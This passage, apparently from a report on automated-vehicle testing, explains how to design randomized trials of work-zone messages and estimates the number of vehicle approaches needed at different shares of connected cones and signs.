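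Testing how messages affect a vehicle's driving requires separate runs at the same work zones, with messages switched on and off in random order, because recordings can't show how the vehicle would have driven with different information. The messages should come from ordinary crews and agency systems, with their usual delays and mistakes. If researchers enter a perfect description of each closure, as in the federal CARMA trial, they leave out one of the main sources of error.

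The size of the trial needed depends heavily on how many devices are connected. If all of them were connected and misses fell from 5% to 0.5%, researchers would need roughly 200 independent device approaches with messages and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If only 10% were connected, misses would fall only to 4.55%, and researchers would need about 35,000 approaches of each kind. A trial in a fully equipped work zone is therefore much more practical, but its result would have to be scaled down to predict the benefit on roads where most cones and signs have no radio.
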